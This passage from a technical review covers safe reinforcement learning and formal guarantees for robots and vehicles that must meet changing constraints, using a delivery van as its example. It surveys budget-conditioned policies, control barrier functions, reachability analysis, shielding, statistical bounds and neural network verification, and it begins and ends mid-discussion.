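Adding more trained policies to the mixture does not reliably help either. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of training budgets for the TRPO mixture from three to six, the average excess across four tasks fell from 16.72 to 12.49, but the excess for the car rose from 7.84 to 11.90. They left the ant out of this comparison.

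They also removed parts of CCPO to find out which mattered. Removing the split value functions raised the ant's average excess from 3.13 to 10.66, while removing the budget-by-budget optimisation raised it only to 3.51. On the drone's circle task, the same removals raised the excess from 0.32 to 8.67 and 2.36 respectively. Much of the method's safety therefore seems to come from estimating costs well at unseen budgets.

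### Between the training budgets and beyond them

Ten of the 13 test budgets were absent from training. The policy has to interpolate for six of them (25, 30, 35, 45, 50 and 55), which lie between training budgets, and extrapolate for the other four (10, 15, 65 and 70), which lie outside the training range. The published averages for unseen budgets combine all ten.

Misreading the budget matters more for safety at the strict end of the range. A policy that treats a budget of 10 as 20 may use twice what it is allowed, while one that treats a budget of 70 as 60 loses some reward but breaks no constraint. A van is also likely to be closest to people when its budget is strict.

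Pooling can hide a failure there. A policy that obeyed every budget from 20 upwards but treated anything lower as 20 would exceed the budget of 10 by 10 and the budget of 15 by 5, so its average excess over the ten unseen budgets would be 1.5. CCPO's average for the car was 1.49, which does not show that CCPO behaved this way but cannot rule it out. Yao and colleagues also plot the cost at each budget, and a safety case would need those separate figures.

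For the ball, the average excess at the ten unseen budgets is 0.83. The average over all 13 budgets would then be at least 0.64, even with no excess at the trained budgets. The reported overall average is 0.59, so it must use a different set of budgets or a different weighting.

A later experiment, reported in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also found violations under strict budgets. It tested simulated policies that adapt by using their recent experience as an input while their parameters stay fixed. A shield makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Average cost stayed within most of the budgets tested and exceeded only those near zero, where small remaining costs were enough to cause a violation. A competing method had an average cost of about 6 when its budget was 1. Mestres and colleagues rely on near-zero budgets to keep the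 probability of any violation low, so a developer who uses their approach needs the policy to work at the budgets where this experiment provides the weakest evidence that it will.

A developer can avoid extrapolating to stricter budgets by training at or below the strictest budget in the constraint range. If the van must handle budgets from 10 to 70, the training budgets should include 10 or lower.

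### Policies trained on recordings

Several other methods learn a budget-conditioned policy from a fixed dataset. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats control as predicting the next action in a sequence, given a target total reward, and adds a cost penalty that adjusts automatically during training. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al.) models how the states and actions in the data vary with the budget, and uses this model to keep the policy from relying on poor estimates for unfamiliar actions.

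*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that switches between policies that balance reward and cost differently. Its results depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. In a simulated button-pressing task, where a cost score of 1 means exactly on budget, one version scored 1.23. Another stayed within budget at 0.50, but its reward score was only 0.03, so it did very little of the task. The reported results for all three methods come from simulated benchmarks.

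Some navigation policies take a risk level as their input instead of a budget. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes such policies, including some that become more cautious as obstacles get closer. Changing the risk level changes how much weight the policy gives to bad outcomes, but it does not set a limit on cost. A developer who raises the level gets a more cautious policy but still has to find out which constraints it meets.

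### Changing the cost function

A new rule such as "No Overtaking" requires a new cost function. Girstl and colleagues accommodate it by refitting weights, using a method based on successor representations.

They describe each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and they approximate the cost as a weighted sum of those features, $c(s,a)\approx w_c\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The network learns the successor features $m(s,a)$, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate after taking action $a$. The expected future cost is then

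$$Q_c(s,a)\approx w_c\cdot m(s,a)$$

Suppose an action is likely to lead to three seconds of overtaking and five seconds in a bus lane. Ignoring discounting, the future cost is 3 if only overtaking has a cost of 1 per second, and 5 if only driving in the bus lane does. The predictions in $m$ are the same in both cases, and only the weights change. CCPO splits its value functions in a similar way, but it separates out the budget and keeps the cost function fixed.

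The features must contain what the new rule refers to. A weighted sum that includes the van's speed can make cost rise steadily with speed, but it cannot produce a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at 20 mph unless the features also record which speed band the van is in. The totals in $m$ also depend on how the policy behaves, so if the van takes quite different routes under a new rule, the old predictions no longer describe what it will do.

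Girstl and colleagues tested the method, SafeDSR, in simulated two-dimensional grids, where an agent had to reach a goal while taking no more than five steps in forbidden cells. Before any change in the rules, SafeDSR succeeded in about 70% of attempts in a one-room grid, while the best competing methods succeeded in more than 80%. It outperformed them in larger grids, succeeding in more than 60% of attempts with two rooms and more than 30% with three. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for these tasks but left most of the competing methods at their default settings, which may account for some of its lead.

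They then changed the forbidden area from a diamond to a square. Refitting the reward and cost weights was enough to move the agent's paths away from the new area. In a harder test, they swapped the forbidden and permitted areas. The agent again found a usable path, although further training of the whole network sometimes made it worse. They attribute this to the fact that an agent has little experience of an area it has learned to avoid when that area becomes the only way through. Agents did better if their feature network was first trained on random observations from the whole grid.

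The refitting needs examples of the new cost. A van should not collect them by breaking the new rule, but a developer who knows the rule could use it to label old recordings. SafeDSR also chooses from a short list of actions, so it would need further work before it could control steering or braking continuously.

### Constraints supplied to generative robot policies

Two methods from 2026 put constraints on robots that learned from human demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning. Both use flow-matching policies, which turn random noise, step by step, into a short sequence of movements. Such a policy can produce several plans for the same situation, so a constraint can rule out some and leave others.

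Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, supply the constraint only when the robot is in use. The policy might have learned to pick up an apple, for example, and then find a cup in the way. CS-Pi first draws a plan from the policy. If the plan is unsafe, it finds the nearest safe plan, adds noise to it, and runs the policy again from there. The amount of noise depends on the distance $\delta$ between the unsafe plan and the nearest safe one. On a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is a finished plan, the policy restarts from

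$$n=\frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

where $k$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A nearly safe plan gets only a small adjustment, while a very unsafe one gets enough noise for the policy to switch to a different route, such as passing the cup on the other side. The loop stops when the policy produces a safe plan or reaches a maximum number of attempts. In the obstacle tests, CS-Pi then used the nearest safe plan if no attempt had succeeded.

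Projection, which replaces a plan with the nearest safe one, often avoids the obstacle but fails the task. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared projection with CS-Pi on a simulated arm that had to take a cube from a shelf, with obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations. Over 150 tasks, projection collided in 6.0% and completed 55.3% safely, while CS-Pi collided in 3.3% and completed 81.3% safely. Without any constraint handling, the policy collided in 80%.

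They then ran CS-Pi on a physical Franka arm that had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate, using boxes around obstacles estimated from camera images. In 20 trials per method, CS-Pi completed the task safely 11 times, projection 8 times and the unmodified policy twice. The difference between CS-Pi and projection could easily be due to chance. The robot estimated the obstacles' positions once per trial and nothing in the scene moved, so the tests did not cover a constraint that changes while the arm moves. CS-Pi can also choose a movement that is safe for now but leaves no safe way to continue.

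Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, build the constraint into training as well as use. As the policy turns noise into movements, a safeguard checks each step $d$ and shortens it if it would cross a limit. For limits of the form $g_i\cdot x\le b_i$, the largest permitted fraction of the step is

$$\alpha=\min_{i:\,g_i\cdot d>0}\;\frac{b_i-g_i\cdot x}{g_i\cdot d}$$

The safeguard uses the full step if $\alpha$ is at least 1, and the fraction $\alpha$ of it otherwise. If the starting point satisfies the limits, the finished commands do too. This guarantee covers only the limits written into the formula, such as those on joint positions and the change in position between commands, not obstacles that those limits leave out.

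Their simulations also show that training on safe demonstrations does not ensure that a policy obeys its limits. They set the joint limits from the smallest and largest values in the training data, so every demonstration obeyed them. Yet a policy trained on these demonstrations without the safeguard kept to the position limits in only 51% of its steps. With the safeguard, every step complied, and the average success rate over four tasks rose from 75% to 80%.

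Ma and colleagues ran each of two tasks five times on a physical two-armed ALOHA robot. The policy with the safeguard stayed within its limits and succeeded in all ten runs. The unconstrained policy succeeded in nine and left the permitted corridor in a task where it guided a ball along a track.

The limits in these tests were already present in training, and another of their results suggests that this matters. In a simulated shoe-placing task, they kept the safeguard but stopped the policy from learning how the safeguard shortened each step. Every step still obeyed the limits, but the success rate fell from 98% to 3%. A policy that is given new limits after training might likewise obey them but fail at its task.

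The same group later handled constraints that can be checked by a program but not written as a formula. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, by Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), a collision checker returns only yes or no, and the safeguard finds the boundary by testing points along each step. In simulation, all steps passed the check with the safeguard, compared with 78% for the original policy. The robot succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts, compared with 13 without the safeguard, and planning each sequence of movements took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.07.

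### Tests on physical robots and cars

Five searches of preprints from January 2025 onwards found no test of a budget-conditioned reinforcement learning policy on a physical robot or car. The evidence that one network can keep costs within a range of different budgets comes from simulation. The searches did not cover policies that take a speed limit or force limit as an input, so physical tests of those may exist.

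Reinforcement learning policies with fixed constraints have run on real robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) covers a walking policy for Bolt, a two-legged robot. During training in simulation, an episode could end when the robot broke a constraint. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) reports a robot that rose to an upright pose from all 19 starting poses tested, nine of which were harder than those in simulation. Mestres and colleagues changed the height limit for their crawling humanoid, but only during training.

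Where developers have changed a limit on a real robot after training, a separate component has enforced it. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a single learned walking policy controlled a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree H1, using a numerical description of each robot's body as an input. To test altered knee limits, the researchers added software that kept knee commands within the new range. The commands therefore obeyed the limits whatever the policy did, and the test is evidence about how well the policy walks under those limits.

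A separate component may be necessary even for fixed limits. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a learned walking policy without correction broke limits about 10 times a second on a real robot, mostly by demanding too much torque. In simulation, the same kind of policy exceeded its torque limits about three times a second, and an optimiser that corrected its commands reduced violations to zero.

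When an outside component enforces a limit, the policy does not receive that limit as an input and cannot plan for it. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a legged robot with a learned policy and a separate controller that follows the policy's planned movements within set limits. The researchers narrowed the range of a hip joint without changing the policy, and the joint stayed within each new range. But the leg had to swing faster to maintain the target speed of 1 metre per second. When the range became too small, the robot could not reach that speed.

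This arrangement would suit the van's speed limit, because software can cap the speed that the policy requests. Clearance is harder to enforce this way, because the distance to a pedestrian depends on what the pedestrian does as well as on the van's next command. Capping a command once the gap has fallen below 2 metres is too late.

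## Mathematical guarantees that cover a range of constraints

The van has to start braking well before it reaches the clearance it must keep from a pedestrian, so a proof of safety has to cover the next several seconds as well as the present moment. For a constraint-adaptive policy, the proof also has to hold for every value in the constraint range. Most such proofs use a safety certificate, a function that distinguishes states where the machine can still keep the constraint from states where it cannot.

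### Forward invariance

A set of states $\mathcal{S}$ is forward invariant under a policy if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it:

$$s_0\in\mathcal{S}\;\Rightarrow\;s_t\in\mathcal{S}\quad\text{for every }t\ge 0$$

If every state in $\mathcal{S}$ also satisfies the constraint, the machine satisfies it at every moment, with no budget for violations.

The set of states that currently satisfy the constraint is usually too large to be forward invariant. For example, if the van is travelling at 30 mph on a dry road, 10 metres from the edge of a pedestrian's clearance, it satisfies the constraint but needs 15 metres to stop. The engineer has to remove such states until every remaining state has at least one available action that keeps the van in the set.

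*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes how a common design can fail. An untrusted controller runs the machine until a simulation of the next few seconds predicts a violation, at which point a backup controller takes over. By then, inertia and delays may have made the violation unavoidable. The handover should happen earlier, at the edge of a set of states from which the backup controller can always keep the machine safe.

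### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $\Phi$ is a certificate that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. Schoellig and colleagues give a general condition on how fast it may fall from one time step to the next. In its simplest form, with a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the condition is

$$\Phi(s')\;\ge\;(1-\kappa)\,\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $\Phi$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the set is forward invariant. With $\kappa=0.1$, the machine may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step.

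Suppose the van drives straight towards a person standing in the road, and let $x$ be the distance left before it enters their clearance. Using $x$ itself as the barrier function does not work. The brakes act on speed, so they hardly affect how far the van travels in the next tenth of a second. At 30 mph with 1 metre left, the van will cross the line whatever it does. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a distance limit therefore needs a certificate that includes speed. For the van, it is enough to subtract the braking distance:

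$$\Phi(s)=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 30 mph, with braking of $b=6$ metres per second squared, $\Phi$ is 5 when the van is 20 metres away and −5 when it is 10 metres away. If the van covers $p$ metres during a step with acceleration $a$, which is negative when it brakes, then

$$\Phi(s')=\Phi(s)-p\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Full braking ($a=-b$) leaves $\Phi$ unchanged, so the van always has at least one action that meets the condition. With $\kappa=0.1$ and steps of a tenth of a second, a van at 30 mph may still accelerate gently at 40 metres. At 20 metres it must brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared, and at 15 metres it must brake almost fully.

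A safety filter can enforce this by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. The proof then holds for any policy, so the engineer doesn't have to analyse the network. But the engineer does have to find a suitable $\Phi$, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as generally difficult for nonlinear systems. The resulting set also usually leaves out some safe states.

Ma, Liu and colleagues instead trained a reinforcement learning policy to satisfy such a condition by itself. The policy had no violations in simulation or in a test that connected a real vehicle controller to a simulation. Their proof assumes that a permitted action exists in every relevant state. The braking formula guarantees this for the van, but a designer has to establish it for each new machine.

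### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the certificate from a model of the machine, so the engineer does not have to guess its form. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative whenever the machine is breaking the constraint. The value function is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible while disturbances such as wind do their worst:

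$$V(s)=\max_{\text{actions}}\;\min_{\text{disturbances}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

The machine can stay safe from $s$ exactly when $V(s)\ge 0$. A program can compute $V$ by starting with $V_0(s)=\ell(s)$ and repeating

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}\,\min_{w}\,V_k\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a,w)$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $w$. The worst margin over the next $k+1$ steps is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin over the $k$ steps after the best available action.

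In a toy version of the example, the van moves along a row of cells. At each step it can change its speed by one cell per step, and it then moves at the new speed. It starts two cells short of the line with a speed of 3, so its margin is 2 and $V_0=2$. Its best option is to brake to a speed of 2, which moves it forward two cells and leaves a margin of 0, so $V_1=0$. Braking again moves it one cell over the line, so $V_2=-1$. The value then stays at −1 because the van stops in the following step. The recursion therefore classifies the starting state as unsafe, although the van is still two cells short of the line.

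For the van approaching a stationary person, the exact value function is the braking formula $x-v^2/(2b)$. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes that reachability value functions satisfy the discrete barrier condition, so a filter can use them as barrier functions.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 100 million for four. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the practical limit at about six state variables.

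### Shielding

Shielding uses a model with a finite number of states. Before the policy acts, a program computes which actions lead to a state where a violation is unavoidable, and the shield blocks those actions. If the toy van is four cells from the line with a speed of 2, accelerating would leave it one cell away with a speed of 3, too fast to stop before the line. The shield blocks that action but lets the van brake or hold its speed.

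*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to compute a shield as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. The rules of the game can include logical conditions, so a shield can enforce a rule such as "No Overtaking". When the rules don't suit new circumstances, the paper's method repairs them and computes a new shield. The paper tests the method with learning agents in a simulated mine pump and an Atari game.

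If outcomes are random, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in a simulated grid where an agent could slip into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept committing violations. However, a threshold on each action does not limit the total risk of an episode, because small risks add up over many steps.

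A real van moves continuously, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) warns that dividing continuous motion into a finite model often significantly reduces precision and safety. If one cell of the model covers distances from 10 to 20 metres, a shield that treats every van in it as 15 metres away will allow some unsafe actions, while one that treats them all as 10 metres away is safe but needlessly strict. Smaller cells reduce the problem but add many more states to compute.

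### Adding the constraint to the state

The braking formula can easily cover many constraints at once. If $z$ is the distance to the person and $D$ is the required clearance, the certificate becomes

$$\Phi(s;D,b)=z-D-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The proof is the same for every clearance and every positive braking rate, so the filter only has to insert the current values. Most machines have no such formula, but an engineer can get the same result by treating the constraint parameters $\theta$ as extra state variables that never change:

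$$\tilde{s}=(s,\theta),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t$$

Solving the reachability problem for the larger state gives a value function $V(s,\theta)$, which is a separate certificate for each $\theta$.

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) takes this approach. Each parameter adds a dimension, which soon makes a grid impractical, so the paper uses DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the value function. Training samples random states, times and parameters, and penalises the network wherever its output fails to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

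All the tests were simulated, and the safety controllers came from the learned value function, not from reward-based reinforcement learning. In one test, a fault halved a vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second while it was trying to escape a pursuer. The vehicle narrowly escaped when its controller received the new rate, but collided when its controller kept using the old one. Even in the successful run, the vehicle was already in a state unsafe at the lower rate when the fault occurred, and it survived because the fault happened to clear in time. Treating $\theta$ as constant gives a guarantee for each fixed value, but not for the moment when the value changes.

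Another test, which more closely resembled a changing clearance, had three vehicles, described by nine state variables, and three parameters for the minimum distance between each pair. Borquez and colleagues show that the unsafe region changes size with those distances, but they report no collision rates.

The theorem applies to the exact value function, which a trained network only approximates. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "we do not provide formal safety guarantees on the obtained BRTs". A BRT, or backward reachable tube, is the set of states from which the machine cannot be guaranteed to avoid a violation.

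Jang and Xiao later measured the effect of these approximation errors. Some errors make a safe state look unsafe, which only reduces performance. Others produce false-safe states, which the certificate classes as safe although a violation is unavoidable. Ordinary training does not favour either kind of error. Jang and Xiao tested an updated version of the 2022 method on a simulated car that steered at constant speed among circular obstacles. The method produced false-safe states in every setting with several obstacles. The car collided in up to 0.6% of runs, even though every run started from a state that the certificate classed as safe.

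Jang and Xiao's own method biases errors towards caution. The network's value is the current margin minus a non-negative amount, so it can exceed the margin only by a small smoothing error. Training then enlarges the set of states classed as safe, but penalises the network wherever its value would fall even under the best action. If the value never fell this way inside the set, every state in it would be safe. Training encourages this condition but doesn't guarantee it, and Jang and Xiao write that "no formal soundness is asserted".

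Tests in nine settings with no more than six obstacles near the car found no false-safe states and no collisions. Three other settings had more than six, so the method merged nearby obstacles into larger ones. Tests there found 784 false-safe grid points in one scene and two collisions in 48,000 runs of another setting. A simple input check would have flagged all 784 points, because they involved merged obstacles larger than any in training. A similar check would suit a constraint-adaptive policy, whose software could refuse any constraint value outside the range that the certificate covers.

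Jang and Xiao also tested making a separate certificate for each obstacle and using the lowest value. This fails when the machine can avoid each obstacle alone but not all of them together. For example, a van might be able to steer left around a cyclist or right around a parked car, but have no path that avoids both. Even with almost exact values for each obstacle, this method led to collisions in 1.3% of runs among obstacles arranged as dead ends. Separate proofs for a clearance and a speed limit can fail in the same way, so the certificate has to cover all the constraints that apply at the same time.

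### Statistical bounds for learned certificates

A developer who cannot prove that a learned certificate is correct everywhere can test it on a random sample. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ states independently from the set that the certificate classes as safe. They simulate the machine from each state under the certificate's own controller and count the $k$ runs that end in a violation. They then find an $\varepsilon$ for which

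$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. When this probability is at most $\beta$, the developer can say with confidence $1-\beta$ that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe.

The confidence level reflects the risk of drawing an unrepresentative set of samples, not the probability that a particular trip will be safe. With $\beta=0.001$, at most one set in 1,000 would be so unrepresentative that the bound was wrong. The number of samples needed grows fairly slowly as $\beta$ shrinks. If there are no failures, a bound of $\varepsilon=0.001$ takes 6,905 samples at $\beta=0.001$ and about 36,800 at $\beta=10^{-16}$.

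Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction both lead to this formula. Scenario optimisation finds a solution that satisfies a random sample of constraints, and conformal prediction uses errors on a set of test cases to bound the error on a new case. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

In a simulated problem where three cars had to avoid one another, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed. From these results, the formula gave 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set was safe. Tolerating a few failures helped considerably. Lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about 45%. The analysis includes no disturbances and leaves worst-case disturbances to future work.

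Calibration uses such a sample to repair a certificate by raising the value a state must reach to count as safe until the sample supports the chosen bound. Jang and Xiao calibrated every method to the same statistical level, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. The table gives the percentage of truly safe states that each certificate classed as safe. The figures before and after calibration come from partly different scenes, so small changes mean little.

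| Setting | 2022 method, before | 2022 method, after | Jang and Xiao, before | Jang and Xiao, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Four obstacles | 97.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Eight obstacles | 89.8 | 69.2 | 86.0 | 83.7 |
| Large area, 36 obstacles | 94.4 | 65.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 |

The 2022 method rules out many safe states because a few badly misjudged states raise the threshold everywhere. A van with such a certificate would brake in many situations it could handle safely.

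The bound is an average over the states the developer sampled, which is a more serious limitation for a constraint-adaptive policy. If 1% of the sampled states are on ice, a bound of 0.1% on the whole set could still hold even if 10% of the icy states were unsafe. The same problem arises if the sample contains few examples of the strictest clearance. A policy may also visit the misjudged states much more often than they appear in a random sample, for example because driving close to the edge of the safe set saves time.

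The developer can instead test each context separately. For twenty combinations of road condition and speed limit, bounding the failure probability of each at 0.1% would take a total of 138,100 simulated runs without a failure. With $\beta=0.001$ for each, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong is at most 2%. This many runs is practical in simulation but hardly on a road, and each bound still applies only to the average within its context.

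The test data must also resemble the data in service. Conformal prediction assumes that test and service cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that data from feedback control often violates this assumption. Each state depends on the previous action, so successive moments of one drive are not independent samples. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem in their test by drawing each starting state independently, but the van will not encounter states independently in service.

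### Verifying the policy network itself

With a filter, the safety proof doesn't depend on the policy. Direct verification tries to prove that the policy network keeps the machine safe without a filter. A program starts with a box of possible states, such as every distance from 40 to 41 metres combined with every speed from 8 to 9 metres per second. It computes bounds on the actions the network could choose in that box, then uses them to compute a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If no box overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe from every state in the first box for that length of time. If a box overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes also contain states that the machine can never reach.

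The boxes can grow quickly. Suppose the speed is between 8 and 9, and the policy always removes the excess over 8. The next speed is always 8. But a program that treats the speed and the reduction as unrelated subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between 8 and 9, and gets a range from 7 to 9. Splitting the box at 8.5 and treating each half separately narrows the range to between 7.5 and 8.5.

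Modern tools combine such splitting with bounds that track how the quantities are related. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on a tool that encloses the network's output between linear functions of its input, then splits only the boxes where the result is inconclusive. The tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can also check a barrier condition throughout a box of states. If the check succeeds, it gives a learned certificate a proof over that box instead of a statistical bound.

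*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows the current reach of this approach by comparing six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, all of them mathematical models controlled by small neural networks. Eight problems had a requirement that held, and the paper's own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of these. The largest systems among the six had six state variables, and the longest proofs covered 50 steps. No tool could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables over 40 steps, so having few state variables does not guarantee success. The docking problem had a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a wide area of starting positions. The competition's 2026 round again had 12 problems, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

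One of the 2025 problems resembles the van's. A car follows another that brakes suddenly, and the following car's network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. CLIPPER proved this in half a second of computing time, but the proof covers only five seconds of driving. The network takes the desired speed and time gap as inputs, and the problem fixes them at 30 metres per second and 1.4 seconds. To verify a constraint-adaptive policy, a developer would replace these two fixed values with ranges. The starting box would gain a dimension for each parameter, and the program would probably have to split it many more times.

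Guarantees are harder still to prove for systems that rely on camera images. Akinwande and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated emergency braking system that controlled a car from images. The study divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells, of which 3,868 were neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. A second neural network generated the images, so even a complete proof would cover only the images that this network can produce.

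Two methods work around these limits. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* puts the limit for direct verification at hundreds of neurons, while a generative motion planner may have millions. It leaves the planner unverified and instead verifies a small controller that follows the planner's path. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that a program can convert exactly into a logic circuit. When verification fails, the method changes the part of the circuit that caused the failure. Earlier controllers of this type performed about as well as ordinary networks on difficult simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid.

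### What the theorems assume

Each guarantee depends on assumptions that someone has to support with evidence.

| Method | Model of the machine | Disturbances | State estimate | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Correct equations of motion, with a permitted action in every certified state | Absent, or within a stated bound | Exact, or with a known maximum error | Correctly written into the function |
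| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Correct equations and actuator limits | Within a stated bound | Exact, or with a known maximum error | Correct margin, and constant parameters |
| Shielding | A finite model that includes every real outcome | Correct outcomes or probabilities | The correct cell | Correctly written in the model's terms |
| Statistical bound | An accurate simulator | The same in tests and service | Exact, or with realistic errors in the tests | Sampled as often as it occurs in service |
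| Network verification | Correct equations and unchanged network weights | Within a stated bound | Accurate inputs to the network | Fixed, or within a stated range |

A common objection is that such a guarantee covers only the model, so the theorem can be correct while the real van is unsafe. Suppose the van is travelling at 30 mph, 20 metres from the pedestrian's clearance. A certificate that assumes dry-road braking gives $\Phi=5$. If the road is wet and braking is half as strong, the true value is about −10. Even with full braking from that point, the van would still be travelling at about 15 mph when it reached the pedestrian.

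An engineer can build the uncertainty into the proof. A certificate that assumes wet-road braking also holds on a dry road, but it requires a braking distance of 30 metres instead of 15. Measurement errors add to this margin. If the distance could be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 metres per second, the van needs about 2 metres more. But covering ice as well would mean keeping 150 metres clear at 30 mph, which would make the van useless in a town. Making the braking rate a parameter of the certificate avoids this, if the van can estimate its grip. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) did this with tyre friction and used the certificate to filter a conventional racing controller on a full-scale car.

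Another reply is that the proof replaces a vague question with one that engineers can answer by measurement. Nobody can test a learned policy in every situation, but a test team can measure whether the brakes always achieve 3 metres per second squared on a wet road. This works well for braking but less well for some other assumptions. Some methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, to represent what the engineer does not know about the machine. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes the assumptions behind these methods' guarantees as nearly impossible to validate by experiment.

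The certificate can also change during operation. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the value function to match changes in the machine or its surroundings. Such a method must detect the change and complete the update while the van can still brake.

The objection means that a real van can't be called "proved safe", but the proof is still useful. It rules out one source of failure, a controller that breaks the constraint even when the machine behaves as expected, and the test team can use its assumptions to decide what to measure. None of the replies helps if the constraint itself is wrong. For example, if the software mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the van may be guaranteed to leave a clearance of 1.5 metres when it needs to leave 2.

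## Knowing which constraint and conditions apply

A certificate can be correct for every clearance and every level of grip, yet the van can still be unsafe because it uses the wrong values. Its overall risk has two parts:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation})\;\le\;\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong context})+\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}\mid\text{right context})$$

Suppose violations occur on 0.1% of the trips where the van has the right context, and it has the wrong context on 1% of all trips. By the formula, the overall risk is at most 1.1%. A certificate ten times as reliable would lower this bound only to 1.01%, so the developer would gain more by improving how the van identifies its context.

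A machine can get the context by measuring it, by taking an instruction from a person, or by recognising a situation that triggers a rule. The van might estimate the grip of its tyres, or an operator might enter a temporary speed limit. In England, street lights usually mean a 30 mph limit even without a sign, so the van would have to recognise the lights and apply the rule. Measurements are usually a little wrong, so the engineer needs to know how much error the machine can tolerate. Instructions and recognised rules are more often entirely right or entirely wrong.

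### Measuring the track and the grip

The friction-conditioned certificate of Sahin and colleagues shows what happens when a measured value is wrong. Its constraint is that a car must stay between the edges of a track. If $w$ is half the width of the track and $e$ is the distance of the car's centre of gravity from the centre line, the margin is

$$\ell(s)=w-|e|$$

One neural network approximates the reachability value function for many contexts. Besides the car's state, it takes in the shape of the track edges over the next 254 metres, the strength of possible disturbances, and the friction coefficient $\mu$, which can range from 0.4 to 2.0. The friction coefficient is the largest force the tyres can exert on the road, divided by the weight they carry. At the test site it is 0.92, so the car can brake or corner at up to about 9 metres per second squared.

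The certificate runs as a safety filter that chooses among 129 possible actions at each step. If all of them would use up the margin too quickly, a learned recovery policy takes over.

None of the tests applied the filter to a reinforcement learning policy. In simulation, it corrected a conventional controller that followed a racing line. Sahin and colleagues had deliberately tuned this controller badly, so that it left the track in every run without the filter. On the real car, the filter corrected a professional driver and a conventional racing controller.

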